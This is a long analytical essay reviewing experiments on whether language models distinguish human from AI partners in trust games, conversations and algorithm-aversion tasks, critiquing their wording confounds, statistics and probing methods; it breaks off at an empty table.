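Five models have gaps of $0.80 or more. The gap is small in text-davinci-003 and slightly reversed in the last three models. A ceiling effect cannot explain these small gaps, since none of the four models sent more than about $6 on average under any label.

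Almost nothing changed Llama 2 70b's behaviour. Xie and colleagues also tried telling the models that the partner was male or female, ordering them to trust or not to trust, and asking them to think step by step. In all seven variants, including the two in the table, Llama 2 70b sent between $5.10 and $5.40. Since it sent about the same amount even when told "you must not trust the other player", its lack of response to the word "LLM" reveals little about its attitude toward machines. The model text-davinci-003 is a better example of one that could have shown a penalty but mostly did not. It cut its average to $4.60 when told not to trust, but sent an LLM almost as much as a person.

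The effect of instructing models not to trust the other player also helps show how large the bigger gaps are. With that instruction, the amount GPT-4 sent fell to $5.80, the same as it sent to an LLM without the instruction. Vicuna-7b still sent $7.40 when instructed not to trust, but it sent $1.50 less when the other player was an LLM.

### How much could be chance

Xie and colleagues report no significance test for the label, but tests in their appendix allow a rough check. These compare the trust game with a version of the dictator game in which the partner still receives triple the money but cannot return any. GPT-4 sent $6.90 in the trust game and $6.30 in the dictator game, and a one-tailed test on this $0.60 difference gave a p-value of 0.05. With 53 personas in each condition, that implies a standard error of about $0.36. If the amounts vary about as much under the two labels, GPT-4's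 $1.50 gap between them is roughly four standard errors, far more than chance would plausibly produce.

The other models are harder to judge. If the amounts from Vicuna's personas have a standard deviation of $3, which is fairly high for a scale from 0 to 10, the standard error of a gap would be about $0.58. The gaps of $1.50 and $1.20 would then probably be real, but Vicuna-13b's $0.80 could easily be noise. Llama 2 13b's $0.90 is more convincing because Xie and colleagues mention that its amounts cluster closely together. The three negative gaps don't look distinguishable from zero, except possibly Llama 2 70b's, which is only $0.20 but comes from amounts that also cluster.

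The number of models that favour the person is weak evidence of a gap. If the label made no difference and each model were equally likely to lean either way, at least six of the nine would favour the person about a quarter of the time. The nine are also not independent, since three are Vicunas and four come from one company. The main evidence for a gap is its size in a few models, especially GPT-4.

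### More than the label changed

The two labelled prompts differ in more than the partner's identity. For the human partner, Xie and colleagues added the sentence "The other player is a real person" to the end of the persona and left the game's instructions unchanged. For the machine partner, they rewrote the instructions to begin with "Suppose", which makes the game sound hypothetical. The new instructions also replace "another player" with "a complicated LLM", use "LLM" in place of "the other player", and refer to the partner as "it". The gap therefore includes any effect of the word "complicated", the more hypothetical opening and the label's position in the prompt.

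"Complicated" is a poor word choice because people might send less to anyone described that way. "Real" may also have its own effect. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct sent about $0.60 less after reading that its partner was a real person, compared with $0.80 less after an order not to trust. This is a strange reaction to a human partner, and it suggests that some models respond to the mere presence of an extra sentence.

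The unlabelled game can't show whether the amounts fell because the partner was a machine or because the prompt was reworded. For GPT-4 and all three Vicunas, the unlabelled amount is closer to the human amount than to the machine amount. People in the ChatGPT experiment of Dvorak and colleagues showed a similar pattern, treating an unknown partner much like a known human. But the unlabelled and human prompts share nearly all their wording, while the machine prompt is worded differently, so the rewording alone could have produced the same results.

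The gender comparison was better controlled, because Xie and colleagues only added "male" or "female" before the word "player". GPT-4 sent $7.50 to women and $6.70 to men. The same test for the machine penalty would add "human" or "AI" before "player" and change nothing else.

### Whether an "LLM" is a bot

The paper describes this result as a preference for humans over agents, but Xie and colleagues told the simulated subjects that their partner was an "LLM". They did not spell out the abbreviation or call the partner an "agent", a "bot", an "AI" or a "machine". Most of the text these models were trained on probably predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Before then, few people outside the field used "LLM" to mean a large language model, and it more often meant a law degree. A chef in Miami, another of the personas, would have had little reason to know the newer meaning.

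The paper includes GPT-4's reasoning for one persona with the partner labeled as a human and as an LLM. The persona appears to be Emily Johnson, based on details about her parents and her introversion. With a human partner, she cites her belief "in the goodness and fair play in people", expects to get back at least what she gave, and sends all $10. With the LLM, she sends $5. She calls it a "stranger", speaks of investing in its kindness, and wonders, "Will they reciprocate my trust, or will they exploit my generosity?" She never mentions that this partner is a computer program, even though she is a software engineer.

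This could be an ordinary worry about an anonymous partner, with the abbreviation making the partner seem a little more obscure. The machine penalty in people depends on their thinking that the partner is a machine, and it is not clear that the simulated subject thought so. One persona out of 53 is not conclusive, and its stated reasons may not be the real ones. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), a study partly inspired by this one, cites research showing that models' written reasoning often does not reflect how they make decisions. That makes the example weaker evidence of confusion, but it equally weakens such passages as evidence of a human-like distrust of machines.

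Even a model that understood the abbreviation "LLM" would be responding to a particular kind of machine. The students in Barak and Costa-Gomes's study expected ChatGPT and Claude to reason well, and Jiang and colleagues found that people cooperated differently with the same partner when its description changed from a rule-following program to a language model. Most of the human experiments on the machine penalty used "bot", "AI" or a product name, and none used "a complicated LLM".

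### Distrust or a smaller gift

In the trust game, a player may send money because they expect some of it back or because they are happy for the partner to have it. Xie and colleagues separated these motives by comparing the trust game with a dictator game, in which the partner could not return anything. People sent $6.00 in the trust game and $3.60 in the dictator game, so about 40% of what they sent in the trust game depended on the chance of a return. GPT-4's personas sent $6.90 and $6.30, so less than 10% of what they sent depended on it.

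This bears on the label gap, although the paper does not draw the connection. If the hope of a return is worth only $0.60 to GPT-4's personas, then giving up all hope of a return from an LLM should cost the LLM about $0.60, not $1.50. The remaining $0.90 would have to come from something else, such as less goodwill towards the partner, a sense that money is wasted on a program, or the changes in wording. (This assumes that expecting nothing from a partner who could pay is no worse than facing one who cannot. People often mind betrayal more than bad luck, and GPT-4's personas may as well.)

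Xie and colleagues did not run a dictator game with labelled partners, which would have tested this directly. Makovi and colleagues found that people share less with a bot that makes no decisions, so a drop in goodwill would be consistent with human behaviour. It would, however, be a different result from the drop in trust that Xie and colleagues report.

The simulated subjects also played only as first players under the two labels, so the test left out the role with the clearest opportunity to exploit a machine. Karpus and colleagues found their largest gap among American second players.

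### A result without a human counterpart

In most of their experiments, Xie and colleagues compared the models' choices with people's. These comparisons covered the hope of a return, risk, the willingness to rely on a person instead of a gamble, and repeated play. The paper presents no human data for the label. Its main claim, that "GPT-4 agents manifest high behavioral alignment with humans", therefore rests on the other comparisons, which don't show whether people would respond to the label as the models did.

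Even in the other comparisons, the agreement is mostly one of direction. The possibility of a return raised human giving by $2.40 and GPT-4's by $0.60, a quarter as much. In another game, players chose between a sure $5 and a 46% chance of $10. When the outcome depended on whether another player proved trustworthy, 54% of people took the chance, compared with 29% when it was a plain gamble. For GPT-4 the figures were 72% and 21%, so its preference for relying on a person was about twice as large as the human one. (The other eight models took the chance at least 68% of the time in both versions.)

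GPT-4 got the sign of the label gap right both times, but overestimated its size once and underestimated it once. If GPT-4 shows a gap of $1.50, one can't infer whether people playing the same game would show a gap of $0.70, $6 or something else.

Repeated games give stronger but looser grounds for comparison with humans. Xie and colleagues identified three regularities in human games: partners usually return more than the sender gave up, the share returned stays fairly stable until the last round, and the amounts do not fluctuate sharply. Each pattern appeared in 15 or 16 of the 16 pairs of GPT-4 personas, while the counts for GPT-3.5 were 11, 11 and 7. Partners were not labelled as human or machine in any of these games, so the results are evidence that GPT-4 can keep up a plausible exchange, but not that it would behave differently with a machine.

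Human studies cannot easily provide the missing benchmark. In one of the experiments described earlier, first players in the trust game treated the AI about the same as a human. In another, they were 12 percentage points less likely to trust ChatGPT. GPT-4's gap of 15% of the stake isn't directly comparable to that second result, though the numbers are close, because the people made a yes-or-no decision and GPT-4's gap is a drop in the average amount sent. The comparison shows at most that several models have a gap in the same direction as the one Dvorak and colleagues found.

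The smallest Vicuna also has a bigger gap than the largest, and Llama 2 has a gap at 13 billion parameters but none at 70 billion. Xie and colleagues found that larger models generally behaved more like humans, so one would expect the opposite pattern if the gap were simply part of a growing resemblance to people.

It is also unclear whether this preference belongs to the model or to the person it simulates. The project page for *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* describes the gap as a "natural inclination" of language model agents to trust humans over fellow agents, with benefits for teams that mix the two. This reading treats the player as an AI, but the prompt had told the player that it was Emily Johnson, so the gap could instead reflect how a simulated human treats a bot. Both readings predict less money for the LLM, and the experiment cannot separate them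 because every simulated subject had a persona. Separating them would have required a condition in which GPT-4 played as itself.

### Models that play as themselves

Long and Teplica ran such a condition with a different game and newer models. They gave the models no human identity because they wanted to know how AI systems will treat one another. Two models played 20 rounds of a public goods game, each receiving 10 points per round. Contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and split equally, so each point contributed gave each player 0.8 points. GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3 235B, 100 times for each combination of instructions.

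In half of the games, each model was told that its opponent was another AI agent. In the other half, it was told, falsely, that it was playing a copy of itself. No model was told that it was playing a human, so the study cannot compare play against opponents labelled human and AI, or show whether there is a machine penalty. Long and Teplica suggest adding a human-labelled opponent in future work.

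The study does show that two labels for a machine can have different effects. When the instructions told both players to maximise their own points, labelling the opponent with the model's own name instead of "another AI agent" raised average contributions by between 2.0 and 3.3 points out of 10. When the instructions told both to put collective welfare first, it lowered contributions by between 0.4 and 2.8 points. With neutral instructions, it raised them by half a point or less. For every model except Llama 4, differences of two or three points appeared in the first round, before an opponent had done anything. An effect measured with the label "another AI agent" might therefore not hold for "GPT-4o", let alone for "a bot".

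These effects were fragile. In a second study, Long and Teplica reworded the instructions, stopped reminding the models every round whom they were playing and no longer asked for their reasoning. They describe the differences as less pronounced but preserved, though their table supports "less pronounced" better than "preserved". When both players were told to maximise their own points, the effect of the model's own name fell from between 2.0 and 3.3 points to between −0.6 and 0.5. Across all combinations of models and instructions, 14 of the 36 average differences changed sign. When four real copies of Claude Sonnet 4 then played together with instructions to favour the group, they contributed up to 2.5 points more under their own name, whereas in the first study they had contributed less under the same instructions and label.

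The effect of the reminders seems to have depended partly on who the models treated as the sender. In 35 rounds of the first study, Claude Sonnet 4 referred to a "human", sometimes meaning whoever kept repeating the rules. In one case it inferred from the name that its opponent was an AI, "which might have different strategic considerations than a human player". Such remarks were rare in 18,000 rounds of play. But a model trained as an assistant normally receives its messages from a person, so it may treat an unlabelled partner as a person by default. If so, an unlabelled partner is no more a neutral baseline for models than it was for people.

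If rewording can reverse a label's effect in models from 2025, the rewritten prompt in the trust game becomes a more serious problem. Xie and colleagues used only one wording for each label, so their results don't show whether GPT-4's $1.50 would stay the same with different wording.

Their result also comes from older models, which OpenAI, Meta and the other developers have since replaced several times. New models may play differently for reasons unrelated to labels. Long and Teplica cite a 2025 public goods experiment in which models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1 series, often defected while others mostly cooperated. The meaning of the label has changed too, because current models have learned from several years of people praising, mocking and complaining about chatbots, and from a great deal of text that chatbots wrote. A current model given Emily Johnson's biography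 and a partner labelled "LLM" would be very unlikely to think the label meant a law degree, but whether it would send $5 is unknown.

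## Simulated conversations with AI partners compared with real ones

Labelling a partner as human or AI can change how people talk, as well as how much money they send. Rachel Metzgar, a doctoral student in psychology at Princeton University, and her colleagues studied this in people and in two language models. In each experiment, they labelled some partners human and others AI, although every partner was the same language model. Metzgar designed the model experiments to parallel the human one, which provides a human benchmark that the trust games lacked.

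### Forty conversations in a scanner

According to Metzgar's March 2026 talk *Attributions of Mind to Humans and AI*, 23 people each had 40 spoken conversations while in a brain scanner. An earlier talk, *Thinking Machines or Thinking Minds* (2025), describes the procedure. Participants first saw a topic and the partner's name, which was "Sam" or "Casey" for a human and "ChatGPT" or "Gemini" for an AI. They talked for two and a half minutes, then rated the quality of the conversation and how connected they felt to the partner.

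The ratings favoured the partners labelled human. After 15 participants, quality averaged 3.04 for human-labelled partners and 2.82 for AI-labelled ones, and connectedness averaged 2.72 and 2.40. Both gaps were well beyond chance and were still significant with 23 participants. Some people attributed the difference to what they had heard. One said the humans seemed to pause to think, while the chatbots sounded scripted. Since the same model followed the same instructions under both labels, the label must have affected either what participants heard or how they led the conversation.

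Those instructions required the model to pretend to be human under both labels, so a partner introduced as ChatGPT might talk about its own experiences, which one participant found strange. Part of the lower rating could be a reaction to this mismatch rather than to AI itself.

A larger study also found that the label affects closeness. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 people do a text version of an exercise that helps strangers become close quickly. People or a language model had written the partner's responses in advance. In emotionally engaging exchanges, the model's responses created more closeness than the human ones, but only when they were labelled as human.

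The evidence about what participants said is weaker. Metzgar lists 12 tests on their language, of which three were significant at the 5% level, with p-values between 0.026 and 0.041. Participants used more words and said "like" more often with human-labelled partners, and used more phrases about mental states with AI-labelled ones. None of these results would remain significant after a standard correction for running 12 tests. The difference in word count was also absent when the study had 15 participants (p = 0.83). The combined measure of mental-state phrases was higher with AI-labelled partners, but its strongest component was higher with human-labelled ones, a nearly significant difference, so one of the two directions may be a misprint.

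### The same design with models

For *Comparing LLM and Human Responses to Human- and AI-labeled Partners* (2026), Metzgar and her doctoral adviser, Michael Graziano, used GPT-3.5 Turbo to simulate 50 participants, who had 2,000 conversations in total. Metzgar also ran the experiment with Meta's LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, again simulating 50 participants, who each discussed 40 topics in five-turn conversations.

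The table shows which label had the higher value on each main measure. "None" means no significant difference. Discourse markers are words such as "well" and "you know" that manage a conversation without adding much content.

| Measure | People | GPT-3.5 Turbo | LLaMA-2-13B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectedness | Human | No result given | Human |
| Conversation quality | Human | No result given | AI |
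| Use of "like" | Human | Human | Human |
| Word count | Human (non-social topics) | AI | None |
| Questions | AI (social topics) | Human | Human |
| Mental-state phrases | AI (social topics) | Human | Human |
| Politeness | None | Human | AI |
| Positive sentiment | None | AI | AI |
| Interpersonal discourse markers | None | Human | Human |

The label changed LLaMA-2's results on 17 of 23 measures. Metzgar counts 4 of 23 for people, but her comparison marks six differences, so the count apparently leaves out the two ratings. LLaMA-2 matched the direction of the human effect on two of the six, connectedness and the use of "like". It showed no difference in word count and the opposite effect on questions, mental-state phrases and conversation quality. GPT-3.5 matched the human direction only on "like".

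It isn't clear from the contrast between 17 and 4 whether the model reacted to the label more strongly than people did. An effect of the same size would be easier to detect in the model, because the simulated participants had 2,000 conversations and the people had 920. All 50 simulated participants were also the same model, while 23 people differ in how talkative and polite they are and in what they think of AI. Metzgar gives no effect sizes for LLaMA-2, which would be needed to compare the strength of the two reactions.

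The reversal on conversation quality is the best supported, because the human result does not depend on a borderline test. People felt more connected to human-labelled partners and thought those conversations were better. LLaMA-2 also gave human-labelled partners higher connectedness ratings, but it gave AI-labelled partners higher quality ratings. It may have associated names like GPT-4 with good answers, though the experiment did not test this.

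The two models also differed from each other, with GPT-3.5 more polite to human-labelled partners and LLaMA-2 more polite to AI-labelled ones. People showed no difference. If politeness reflected an attitude to machines that models absorb from human writing, both models should have shifted in the same direction, since they learned from broadly similar text. The opposite results suggest that politeness depends on something specific to each model, such as how its developer trained it as an assistant. Both models used more positive language with AI-labelled partners, which does not look like a prejudice against machines.

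### Whether the models were playing people

Comparing these models with people tests simulation only if the models were playing people. Metzgar's prompt for LLaMA-2 described only the partner. It began "You believe you are speaking to" and continued with a name and a label, such as "Gregory (a human)" or "ChatGPT (an AI)". Metzgar doesn't report telling LLaMA-2 that it was human or giving it a biography like those in the trust games of Xie and colleagues. The abstract of the GPT-3.5 paper mentions no persona either, and it puts "participants" in quotation marks.

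Both models had been trained as assistants, and a model given no other identity will probably talk like an assistant. If so, the studies compare how people and an AI assistant each treat humans and AIs. An assistant may ask a human more questions because much of its job is finding out what people want. Its failure to match people would then be weak evidence of how well it can simulate them. The trust games had the opposite problem, since every player had a persona.

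A persona might not have produced a much better match, however. *Real or Robotic* (Ivey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) took real conversations between people and chatbots and had other models write the human's next message. The simulated messages matched the real ones fairly weakly across 21 measures of wording, grammar, meaning and style.

### Reading and changing the label inside LLaMA-2

The words "a human" and "an AI" could affect a model's style merely by appearing in the prompt. To test this, Metzgar replaced the sentence about the partner with "Your code word for this session is", followed by "a human" or "an AI". None of the 23 measures changed, so the words evidently affect style only when they describe the partner. The trust games did not include this control.

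But the control removed the partners' names as well as their descriptions. In the main experiment, the human partners were always called Gregory or Rebecca and the AI partners ChatGPT or GPT-4. These names have their own associations, so LLaMA-2 could have responded to them even without the label. Giving both kinds of partner the same invented names would separate the effect of the name from that of the label. The human study has the same weakness, since it also measured the two effects together.

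Metzgar next looked for the partner label inside the model. A language model processes text in layers, each of which represents every word or part of a word as a list of numbers called activations. LLaMA-2-13B-Chat has 41 layers, counting the initial one, and each list contains 5,120 numbers. Metzgar recorded the activations just before the simulated participant replied. For each layer, she trained a simple classifier on 80% of the 2,000 conversations to guess the partner label from these numbers, then tested it on the rest.

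The best classifier was right 79.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the average over all layers was 73.6%. With code words, the best result was 55.0%, and no layer was reliably better than chance. LLaMA-2 therefore seems to represent what kind of partner it has when it composes a reply, but not an irrelevant code word made of the same words.

The classifier may have succeeded by detecting a difference in style rather than by reading the partner label. The label changes what the model says, so after a few turns the conversations with human-labelled partners contain more questions and filler words. This would also explain why the classifier failed with code words, which did not change the style. Its above-chance accuracy even in the initial layer supports this explanation. That layer represents each piece of text without its context, so a classifier reading a single position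 there could succeed only if the text at that position differed. Testing the classifier before either side had said anything would show whether it can read the label without cues from the conversation.

A classifier can also find information that the model never uses. Metzgar therefore changed the activations directly, a method called steering, while LLaMA-2 answered 60 questions. At the 15 layers where the classifiers worked best, she altered the activations according to this formula:

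*h*′ = *h* + *N* · *y* · *w*

Here *h* is the original list of activations and *w* is the list of weights that the classifier learned. Setting *y* to +1 steers the activations towards "human partner", setting it to −1 steers them towards "AI partner", and *N* controls the strength of the steering. Steering changed 13 of 21 language measures. The partner label had affected 15 of the 21 in conversation. Steering moved 11 of those 15 in the same direction as the label and none in the opposite direction. It also changed two measures that the label had not affected.

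This is good but not decisive evidence that the direction the classifier found has some influence on how LLaMA-2 writes. Metzgar chose the steering strength (4, out of six values up to 8) partly by how many measures changed, which makes finding effects more likely. She also describes no comparison with steering by the same amount in a random direction, which might disturb the model's style too. Steering did not reproduce four of the label effects, including those on politeness and sentiment, the two language measures closest to an attitude.

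Metzgar's sample answer also raises doubts about what the direction represents. The question was how to ask a neighbour to be quieter without being rude. When pushed towards "human partner", LLaMA-2 gave a rambling answer full of "you know" and stage directions such as "giggle" and "blush". When pushed towards "AI partner", it gave a numbered list of tips, as it did with no push. An assistant's usual partner is a person, so if the direction represented the type of partner, the normal answer should resemble the "human" one. The direction may instead separate chatty human speech from an assistant's prose. One example isn't enough to establish this, but it is consistent with a model writing more like a person when told that its partner is one.

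### A distinction without an attitude

Another test suggests that the classifier's direction involves more than style. Metzgar wrote prompts about humans and AIs for each of ten mental topics, including emotions, agency and attention. One prompt described a person taking a deep breath to calm down, and its counterpart described an AI running a cooldown routine. For each topic, she found the direction in the activations that separated the human prompts from the AI prompts, and measured how closely it aligned with the classifier's direction.

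All ten mental topics aligned more closely with LLaMA-2's distinction between human and AI partners than two controls did. One control contrasted biological processes with their software equivalents, such as a healing wound and a repaired module, and the other contrasted round and angular shapes. Metzgar ran the same test for formality, expertise and helpfulness, and none differed reliably from both controls. The biological control also contrasted humans with AIs, so the words "human" and "AI" alone cannot explain the result for mental topics. Metzgar concludes that LLaMA-2's distinction between partners includes information about minds, but she had not yet established whether that information affects what the model says.

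So LLaMA-2 has probably learned to tell human partners from AI partners, and the distinction affects its conversation. A model would need some such distinction to show a machine penalty, but it could have one and still treat both kinds of partner equally well. An attitude would involve liking, trusting or valuing one kind of partner more, and most of Metzgar's measures don't show whether LLaMA-2 does. Someone may ask a partner more questions out of interest, out of suspicion or from habit, and saying "like" more often to Gregory involves no sacrifice and doesn't benefit him. Metzgar also suggests that the model may have only picked up statistics of language, for instance that text about humans tends to contain more questions than text about AI.

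The measures closest to an attitude conflict. LLaMA-2 reported feeling more connected to human-labelled partners, but it was more polite and positive with AI-labelled ones and rated the quality of those conversations higher. The connectedness ratings, taken alone, would support the claim that the model reproduces the human preference, while the quality ratings would contradict it. The experiments also don't show why the model treated the two kinds of partner differently. LLaMA-2-13B-Chat is a post-trained model, and Metzgar leaves for future work the question of how training on human feedback changes a model's representation of minds.

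Metzgar's CV lists the human study as under review, the GPT-3.5 paper as accepted for the 2026 proceedings of the Cognitive Science Society, and the LLaMA-2 manuscript as in preparation, so the numbers for people and for LLaMA-2 may still change. GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 are from the same generation as the models in the trust games.

### When the AI's traits change instead of its label

*Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, April 2026) used a newer model, GPT-4o, and a much larger human sample. The study varied what the AI was like and compared how simulated and real people responded. It cannot measure a label gap because it did not vary the partner label.

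Two of the five scenarios were negotiations over salary and starting date between a job candidate and an AI hiring manager. In the high-stakes version, one side's gain was the other's loss. In the low-stakes version, the candidate cared less about the starting date, which made a trade possible. The other three scenarios gave the AI a reason to hide something. In one, an AI sales assistant knew that a mid-priced laptop would suit the customer but wanted to sell a more expensive one.

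GPT-4o played both sides in 2,000 simulated conversations. (The paper describes 100 combinations of conditions with ten conversations each, which would make only 1,000.) In the parallel study, 290 people took the human side. Cohen and colleagues set the AI to be high or low in warmth, expertise, adaptability, awareness of the other person's thoughts, and transparency. A transparent AI occasionally showed the other person its private reasoning. The simulated people were high or low in extraversion and agreeableness. The example profile gives the candidate the first name "Human", the surname "Agent" and an age of 22, so the model had a human identity of sorts.

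In the simulated hiring negotiations, the candidate's personality mattered most and the AI's traits made little difference. Extraverted candidates were warmer, and in the high-stakes version they closed more deals and earned more points. Agreeable candidates were also warmer but earned fewer points. Among real people, the AI's transparency had the strongest effects and personality had weaker ones. A language model that scored the transcripts rated the transparent AI as more adaptable and open, but participants found it less truthful and felt less successful in reaching their own goals. Transparency lowered the points from deals when the stakes were high and raised them when the stakes were low.

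The laptop scenario produced the sharpest disagreement. Transparency had the strongest effects among simulated customers, lowering the scores for truthfulness, knowledge gained and financial benefit. Among real customers it raised all three scores, even though those customers rated the transparent AI as less truthful. In another scenario with something to hide, transparency helped achieve the conversation's goals in both studies. In the last such scenario, most simulated effects were weak, while transparency again had the strongest effects among real people. The AI's other traits also affected people, but their effects varied by scenario. For example, adaptability improved most participants' ratings in the high-stakes negotiation but reduced the number of deals.

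The prompts may explain some of the difference in the hiring negotiations. The instructions for the simulated candidate mention "a job recruiter" and "the hiring manager" but never an AI, whereas those for the other three scenarios openly identify the AI. The real participants knew they were dealing with an AI, but the simulated candidate may have had no indication of this unless the hiring manager's own profile revealed it.

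The comparison also exaggerates the role of personality in the simulations. The prompts described how each personality type behaves, for instance that an introvert "may appear distant or reserved", so the model was partly following instructions. Of the 290 real participants, 265 scored high on agreeableness, which left few disagreeable people for comparison.

The human results are noisy as well. Each scenario had 58 people divided among several versions of the AI, so each group had only about a dozen. Cohen and colleagues planned for 13 people per group in the test of transparency and eight in the others, assuming effects of half a standard deviation. An ordinary comparison of two groups would need about 64 people in each to detect an effect of that size reliably. Their method of analysis also estimates the strength of each effect without testing its significance. A reversal in a single scenario,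 like the one involving the laptop, could therefore be due to chance, but the general finding that the AI's transparency mattered to real people is more credible because it held in all five scenarios.

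## Stated trust in algorithms and bets placed on them

Researchers can also ask a simulated subject directly how much it trusts machines, which takes less work than running a game or a conversation. Psychologists have asked people such questions for years, usually about algorithms that give advice or make forecasts. They call it algorithm aversion when people trust or choose an algorithm less than a human who performs no better, and algorithm appreciation when people favour an algorithm whose performance doesn't justify it. Two well-known experiments measured these tendencies, one with ratings and one with bets, and researchers have given versions of both to language models.

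### Ratings and bets in people

In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019), Castelo, Lehmann and Bos asked people how much they would trust a human expert or an algorithm with each of 26 tasks, such as piloting a plane or recommending a romantic partner. Each participant rated only the humans or only the algorithms. On average, people trusted the human more in 77% of the tasks. In *Let the Machine Decide* (2019), a summary for marketers, the same researchers write that people trust algorithms more for tasks that seem objective. People considered algorithms better than human experts at analysing data and giving directions, but worse at hiring employees.

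Clicks on the researchers' online advertisements followed a similar pattern. For dating advice, 2.1% of viewers clicked if the adviser was human and 0.5% if it was an algorithm. For financial advice, the figures were 1.8% and 1.6%.

Strictly speaking, these ratings do not show aversion, because the participants did not know how well the humans or the algorithms performed. Someone who trusts a matchmaker more than a dating algorithm may be right. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, addressed this with a task that had known answers. Their participants played admissions officers at a business school and predicted how well past students had done, and a statistical model made predictions from the same information. Some participants first saw the model's results for 15 students, some saw their own, some saw both and some saw neither. All then chose whether the model's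 next ten predictions or their own would determine a cash bonus.

The model predicted better than the humans did, and participants would have earned more by choosing it. But those who had seen its results, including its mistakes, chose it less often than those who had not. This was true even of people who had seen the model outperform them, clearly so in three of the four studies that tested it. Confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen neither set of results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing a human's mistakes, which were larger, did not consistently lower confidence in the human. Participants who had seen the model's results also chose it less often when the alternative was another participant's predictions, so pride in one's own judgement cannot fully explain the effect.

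People who had not seen the model make mistakes had more confidence in it than in the human. This fits the finding in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) that people prefer algorithmic judgement in various estimation and forecasting tasks. A language model that reproduced human attitudes would therefore need to favour algorithms in some circumstances and avoid them in others.

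### What eight models said

In mid-2024, Jessica Bo, Lillio Mok and Ashton Anderson of the University of Toronto adapted both experiments for eight language models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, two sizes each of Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet. Their paper *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports the results and a rerun on newer models.

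For the ratings, the researchers added one task to the original 26 and asked each model 100 times to rate, from 1 to 100, how much it would trust a specific kind of human expert and an algorithm. All eight models gave the human expert a higher average trust rating. The gap ranged from 5.14 points for Claude 3 Sonnet to 30.68 for Llama 3 70B, and averaged 21.16 for the smaller model in each pair and 15.68 for the larger.

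Tasks with larger gaps in people tended to have larger gaps in every model, and the relationship was stronger in the larger models. But five of the eight models trusted the human expert significantly more on all 27 tasks, including tasks like data analysis and directions, where people prefer the algorithm. The change in design may be partly responsible, since each model rated the expert and the algorithm side by side, which invites a comparison that the human participants didn't have to make.

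The wording mattered here too. The term "a cardiologist" implies expertise that "an algorithm" doesn't. The gap narrowed when Bo and colleagues described the algorithm as an expert and widened when they called it an LLM agent, though all the models still preferred the human under both descriptions. This suggests that the "complicated LLM" in the trust games of Xie and colleagues may have drawn a larger penalty than a plain "algorithm" would have.

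### One bet

The betting experiment used six of the tasks. In each trial, the model saw ten cases with the human expert's prediction, the algorithm's prediction and the actual outcome. One predictor was 90% accurate and the other 50%. The model then had to bet $100 on which would get the next case right.

Bo and colleagues print one trial about heart disease, in which an algorithm and a cardiologist each make predictions for ten patients. The algorithm is right about nine patients and the cardiologist about six, including five that both get right. The model sensibly bet on the algorithm.

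To see how much is at stake with accuracies of 90% and 50%, suppose that a winning bet earns $100 and a losing one costs $100. (The prompt states only that a model that refuses to bet will lose $100.) The average result of backing each predictor is then:

stronger predictor: 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $100 = $80

weaker predictor: 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $100 = $0

The model is not given these accuracies, but ten cases are enough to estimate them. A standard rule for someone with no prior opinion is to add one success and one failure to the record before calculating the success rate. After nine correct predictions out of ten, the estimated chance of being right next time is therefore 10 in 12, or 83%. After five out of ten, it is 50%.

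In half of the trials, the researchers made the human the stronger predictor, so the cardiologist would have about nine correct predictions and the algorithm about five. A model that bets on the predictor with the better record should choose the cardiologist in these trials. Over all the trials, it should bet on the algorithm half of the time.

The models bet on the algorithm 69.9% of the time when the task was predicting student performance and 69.6% when it was predicting whether offenders would reoffend. The preference was weakest on heart disease, where they chose the algorithm in 52.8% of trials and the cardiologist in 34.6%, and made no choice in the rest. A figure of 70% could come from models that always bet on a strong algorithm but bet on a strong human only 60% of the time.

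For each of the 48 combinations of model and task, Bo and colleagues compared how often the model bet on the stronger predictor when that was the algorithm and when it was the human. In 35 combinations, the model was significantly more likely to pick the stronger predictor when it was the algorithm. The reverse was true in three, and the other ten showed no significant difference. Llama 3 8B bet on the algorithm in every trial about reoffending, regardless of the predictors' track records. When both predictors were algorithms, labelled A and B or with random letters and numbers, the models as a group had no consistent preference. The bias therefore seems to come from the words "algorithm" and "human" (or, in the prompt, the name of the profession).

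Two models did not show a consistent preference. Llama 3.1 8B appeared to choose at random. GPT-4 Turbo usually picked the stronger predictor when it picked one, but it often gave a neutral answer instead. Neutral answers made up 9.9% of all answers, and 94% of them came from GPT-4 Turbo, which gave them in roughly three quarters of its trials. Bo and colleagues excluded these answers from their analysis, so GPT-4 Turbo's apparent good judgement is based only on the minority of trials in which it chose a predictor.

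The experiment also omits the original study's main comparison. Dietvorst and colleagues compared people who had seen the algorithm make mistakes with people who had not, but every language model was shown both records before betting. The results show that models favoured algorithms with a given record, but not whether seeing an algorithm err lowers a model's trust in it.

### The rerun in January 2026

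Bo and colleagues repeated both experiments in January 2026 with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout. The large gap in the ratings had disappeared. Averaged over the tasks, only GPT-5's gap differed significantly from zero, and it favoured the algorithm. Its p-value was 0.04, which could easily occur by chance when six models are tested.

All six models nevertheless rated the algorithm above the human more often than expected by chance. The average gap can still be near zero if a model slightly prefers the algorithm on most tasks and strongly prefers the human on a few. The models tended to favour human experts on subjective and interpretive tasks, as did the people in the 2019 experiment, but those people trusted the human more on most tasks.

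It isn't clear whether the models have moved away from human opinion or followed it. Bo and colleagues suggest that the change could come from better reasoning or from training data that reflects a more favourable public view of AI. If people have also come to trust algorithms more since 2019, the old ratings are no longer the right comparison. New human ratings on the same 27 tasks would settle this, but the study did not collect any.

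The bets changed as well. Bo and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the size of the model and the identity of the stronger predictor affect the odds of a correct bet. Their coefficients imply the following chances of a correct bet on a typical task:

| Models | Algorithm is the stronger predictor | Human is the stronger predictor |
|---|---|---|
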